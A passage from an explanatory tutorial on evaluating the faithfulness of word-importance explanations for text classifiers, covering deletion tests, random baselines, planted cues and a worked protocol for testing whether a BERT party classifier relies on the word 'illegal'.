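"Cut" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, but "pensions" is better by sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of these two criteria and a third, infidelity, can rank explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the weights predict for each altered text and the actual change.

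Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers should justify their choice of test by what readers are supposed to learn from the explanation. Comprehensiveness is the natural choice for a claim that predictions depend on certain words. Infidelity suits readers who will take the size of each weight literally.

Any of these scores also needs a comparison with random words, since removing any ten words may lower the probability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* matches the number of words each method removes and includes a random baseline of the same average size. For a single speech, a researcher could draw 99 random sets of ten words. If removing LIME's top ten lowers the probability more than removing any of the 99 does, a random list would have had only a 1% chance of doing as well. Random draws from a speech contain many stop words, so drawing only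 nouns, verbs and adjectives makes the test stricter.

The number of words to remove is another arbitrary choice. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) tests the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens and averages LIME and KernelSHAP results over three random seeds.

A correct list can still fail a deletion test if other words in the speech provide the same evidence. The test can also make LIME look better than it is, because LIME's weights come from the same kind of deletion. The shortened texts may also be unlike anything in the training data, so *When Explainability Meets Privacy* adds softer versions of the test that erase only some of the numbers representing each token. These versions require access to the model's internals.

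### Models with known answers

Nobody has a correct list of the words BERT uses, but researchers can get one from a simpler model and compare it with LIME's. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a decision tree on 1,600 book reviews, and another pair on 1,600 DVD reviews. They limited each model to at most ten words for any one review. On the 400 test reviews of each kind, LIME's ten-word explanations included more than 90% of the words that the models used. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where changing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

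This measures only whether the right words are on the list, not whether they have the right order or sign. For a fuller check, a researcher with a BERT party classifier could train a logistic regression on the same speeches, explain it with the same LIME settings, and compare LIME's weights with each word's coefficient times its feature value. If they disagreed, LIME's list for BERT would deserve little trust. Agreement would be weaker evidence in the list's favor, because BERT can combine words in ways that logistic regression cannot.

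### Planting a cue

One can also train a complicated model so that the most important words are known in advance. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented words to copies of film reviews and Wikipedia comments, and let those words decide the copies' labels. They trained BERT on the copies and the original texts together, then checked whether each explanation method ranked the invented words first.

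The test works only if the model uses the cue, and this was checked in two ways. First, the model trained on the mixture had to be almost always right on new texts containing the cue, and BERT scored at least 99.7%. Second, a model trained only on the original texts had to do no better than chance on those new texts. It scored 50%, so no other words in them could explain the first model's success.

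They used three kinds of cue: a single word, a word that counted only if a second word was also present, and a pair of words whose order decided the label. The table gives the share of cue words that LIME, using 3,000 copies of each text, ranked first (for the single word) or in the top two (for the other kinds).

| Planted cue | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
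| One word | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Word that needs a second word | 88% | 77% | 59% |
| Ordered pair | 77% | 71% | 78% |

LIME almost never missed a single-word cue but often missed one word of a two-word cue. Its results also depended on the settings. With 100 perturbed copies, LIME found the single word in only 67% of the Wikipedia comments, and deleting words gave worse results on average than replacing them with a token for unknown words.

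Classifiers also pick up cues of more than one word from ordinary data. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) scored the tokens of a negative film review that ended with "Rating: 4/10", and "10" scored highest. But "10" would also appear in "9/10", so the useful clue is the combination "4/10".

Some versions of Integrated Gradients did much worse than LIME. When the method started from a text of padding tokens, it ranked the single planted word first in 28% to 79% of texts, depending on the dataset. Jacobs-Harukawa used the same starting point to rank the words of Biden and Trump, but with RoBERTa rather than BERT. His scores may therefore be better than that range suggests, which he could have tested easily by planting a word.

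Bastings and colleagues report only one training run per model, and their cues predict the label perfectly, which real political words never do. A method that finds an invented word may still miss many weak signs of party spread across a speech. The test is most useful for ruling methods out, since a method that can't find a perfect cue is unlikely to find a weak one.

### Training on the extracts alone

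Jacobs-Harukawa tested the scores on the campaign advertisements in a different way. He trained one new classifier on only the highest-scoring parts of each advertisement and another on the advertisements with those parts removed. If the scores were good, the first should stay accurate and the second should get worse.

He made three kinds of extract: the top tenth of the tokens wherever they appeared, the best continuous passage of the same length, and the continuous stretch of positive scores with the highest average. The last took up 19.3% of the text on average. Only the classifier trained on the scattered top tenth was as accurate as the one trained on full texts. All the classifiers trained on the remaining text were less accurate.

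So a tenth of the tokens held enough information to identify the candidate, even when the extract was unreadable. For one Biden advertisement, the top tenth began with a colon, "Donald", a full stop and "grateful". Jacobs-Harukawa concedes that most people would struggle to identify the candidate from an extract like this.

He treats the result as evidence that the scores are faithful, but a new classifier can only show what information the extracts contain. For example, the original classifier might use only "work pays" to identify the party whose members always use both "work pays" and "fair start". An explainer that wrongly picked "fair start" would pass the first half of the test, because a new classifier could learn to identify the party perfectly from that slogan. If the explainer correctly picked "work pays", it would fail the second half, because the leftovers would still contain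 "fair start".

An explainer's selection of text can also reveal the classifier's prediction. If an explainer extracted only commas from texts that the classifier assigned to Biden and only full stops from the rest, a new classifier could reproduce those assignments perfectly from punctuation. The test is still useful for finding passages that distinguish two campaigns, but testing a claim about the original classifier requires querying that classifier.

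### Removing words when the output is random

Deletion tests are harder when a language model writes free text, because the same prompt can give a different answer each time. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) examines which words in a news headline make a model continue it with a right-leaning article. The study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, and a BERT-based classifier that labelled each article as left, centre or right.

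In one test, researchers generated ten articles per headline and kept the headlines that produced more than five right-leaning articles. They then replaced words with underscores, first one at a time and then in groups, and generated ten new articles for each altered headline. A word or group counted as an explanation if replacing it reduced the number of right-leaning articles to five or fewer.

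With only ten runs, a word that has no effect can pass the test by chance. If a headline gives right-leaning articles 80% of the time and masking a word changes nothing, the count of right-leaning results will still be five or fewer about 3% of the time. In a 12-word headline, the chance that at least one such word passes is about a third.

However, chance does not explain all the odd results. For a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Trump to a debate, masking "Trump" reduced OLMo's count from eight to zero, but masking "to" reduced it to one, which is too large a drop to be a likely accident. The underscore may have changed what OLMo wrote. OLMo's headlines had an average of 4.77 explanations out of a possible five, and nearly all were single words, so masking almost any word may have been enough to change its output. Adding an underscore without removing a word would be a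 good control.

A follow-up test gives better evidence. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that had been decisive most often relative to their frequency, and chose 100 unused headlines containing many of them. OLMo continued these with right-leaning articles 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. The topics also differed, so this gap alone does not show that the words were responsible. But when the researchers replaced the words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the figure for the same news stories fell to 31.4%.

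The experiment lacks a control that replaces 20 other words with synonyms. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that such a control matters. The researchers paraphrased sentences in story prompts to make the stories less negative. Paraphrasing the sentences that their method had picked lowered the negativity score from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the improvement came from paraphrasing itself.

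### The smallest decisive set of words

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, search for decisive words in ordinary classifiers with a method called FRED. It makes about 3,000 copies of a text and perturbs each word with a probability of one half. For any set of words c, it computes

drop(c) = average prediction over all copies − average over copies in which every word of c is missing

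FRED reports the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the prediction by at least 15% of the average prediction. For a classifier that requires several words at once, Lopardo and colleagues prove that FRED reports only the one with the fewest occurrences, since removing that word is enough. This is an efficient way to show what would change the prediction, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the other words don't matter.

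FRED also measures the average drop across perturbed copies, which can differ from the effect of deleting the word from the real text. Suppose a classifier starts at 0.20, adds 0.40 if either "cut" or "taxes" is present, and adds 0.20 if "pensions" is present. For a speech with all three words, the average prediction over FRED's copies is 0.60, and it falls to 0.50 over the copies without "cut". FRED could report "cut" as decisive because of this drop of about 17%, although deleting it from the full speech doesn't change the prediction. One extra query, on the speech with only "cut" deleted, would show this.

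There is little data on larger sets of words. Of 3,000 copies, about 750 lack both words in any given pair, but only about three lack every word in a given set of ten.

The comparison of FRED with other methods also shows why deletion tests must remove equal numbers of words. On long film reviews classified by RoBERTa, FRED scored 0.249 for comprehensiveness and LIME scored 0.219, but FRED removed 6.9% of each review and LIME removed 3.8%. A second version of FRED that also removed 3.8% scored 0.209, below LIME. SHAP chose the same words on every run but scored only 0.149.

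### Testing one claim: "the classifier relies on 'illegal'"

Suppose LIME puts "illegal" near the top of a list of conservative words for a BERT classifier with two parties. A researcher could test the claim as follows:

1. **Put a number on the claim before testing it.** For example, in speeches that contain "illegal", deleting the word lowers the conservative probability by at least three percentage points more than deleting a comparable word does.
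2. **Choose new speeches.** Take 200 that contributed neither to training nor to the word list, and include those that the classifier gets wrong. Mark whether each speaker means migration or something else, such as illegal dumping.
3. **Change the word in several ways.** Delete every occurrence, mask every occurrence, and replace the word with "unlawful" and then with "unauthorised". Mihaila and colleagues let a language model write the replacements, but for one word a person can choose them and check that the sentences still make sense.
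4. **Do the same to control words.** In each speech, delete 20 other words one at a time, preferably adjectives that occur about as often.
5. **Compare the effects by speaker.** Subtract the average control effect in each speech, average the differences for each member, and resample the members to get a 95% interval. Otherwise one talkative member could decide the result.
6. **Look for substitutes if the effect is small.** Delete "illegal" together with words such as "illegally" and "border", and compare this with deleting equally large groups of control words.

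The third and fourth steps take 25 queries per speech, including one for the original text. For 200 speeches that makes 5,000 queries, the same number LIME uses by default to explain one speech.

The table gives invented results for the speeches about migration.

| Change to the speech | Average fall in the conservative probability |
|---|---|
| Delete "illegal" | 7 points |
| Mask "illegal" | 6 points |
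| Replace it with "unlawful" | 5 points |
| Replace it with "unauthorised" | 6 points |
| Delete a control word | 1 point |

The first and last rows differ by six points. If the interval for that difference lies entirely above three points, the claim passes. The replacements also show that the classifier responds to the word itself, since near-synonyms do not have the same effect. If replacing "illegal" with "unlawful" or "unauthorised" had lowered the probability by only one point, the classifier would be responding to the idea of illegality, and a list containing only "illegal" would be too narrow.

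The speeches about illegal dumping test whether the effect is specific to migration. If deleting "illegal" from them also lowers the conservative probability by seven points, the classifier treats the word as conservative whatever the subject, and the researcher should not describe the result as a finding about migration. If the interval for the migration speeches includes a drop of three points, the claim fails as stated, however high LIME ranks the word. If the claim succeeds, the researcher would have to retrain with several seeds and repeat the test on each classifier before extending it to other classifiers trained on the same speeches.
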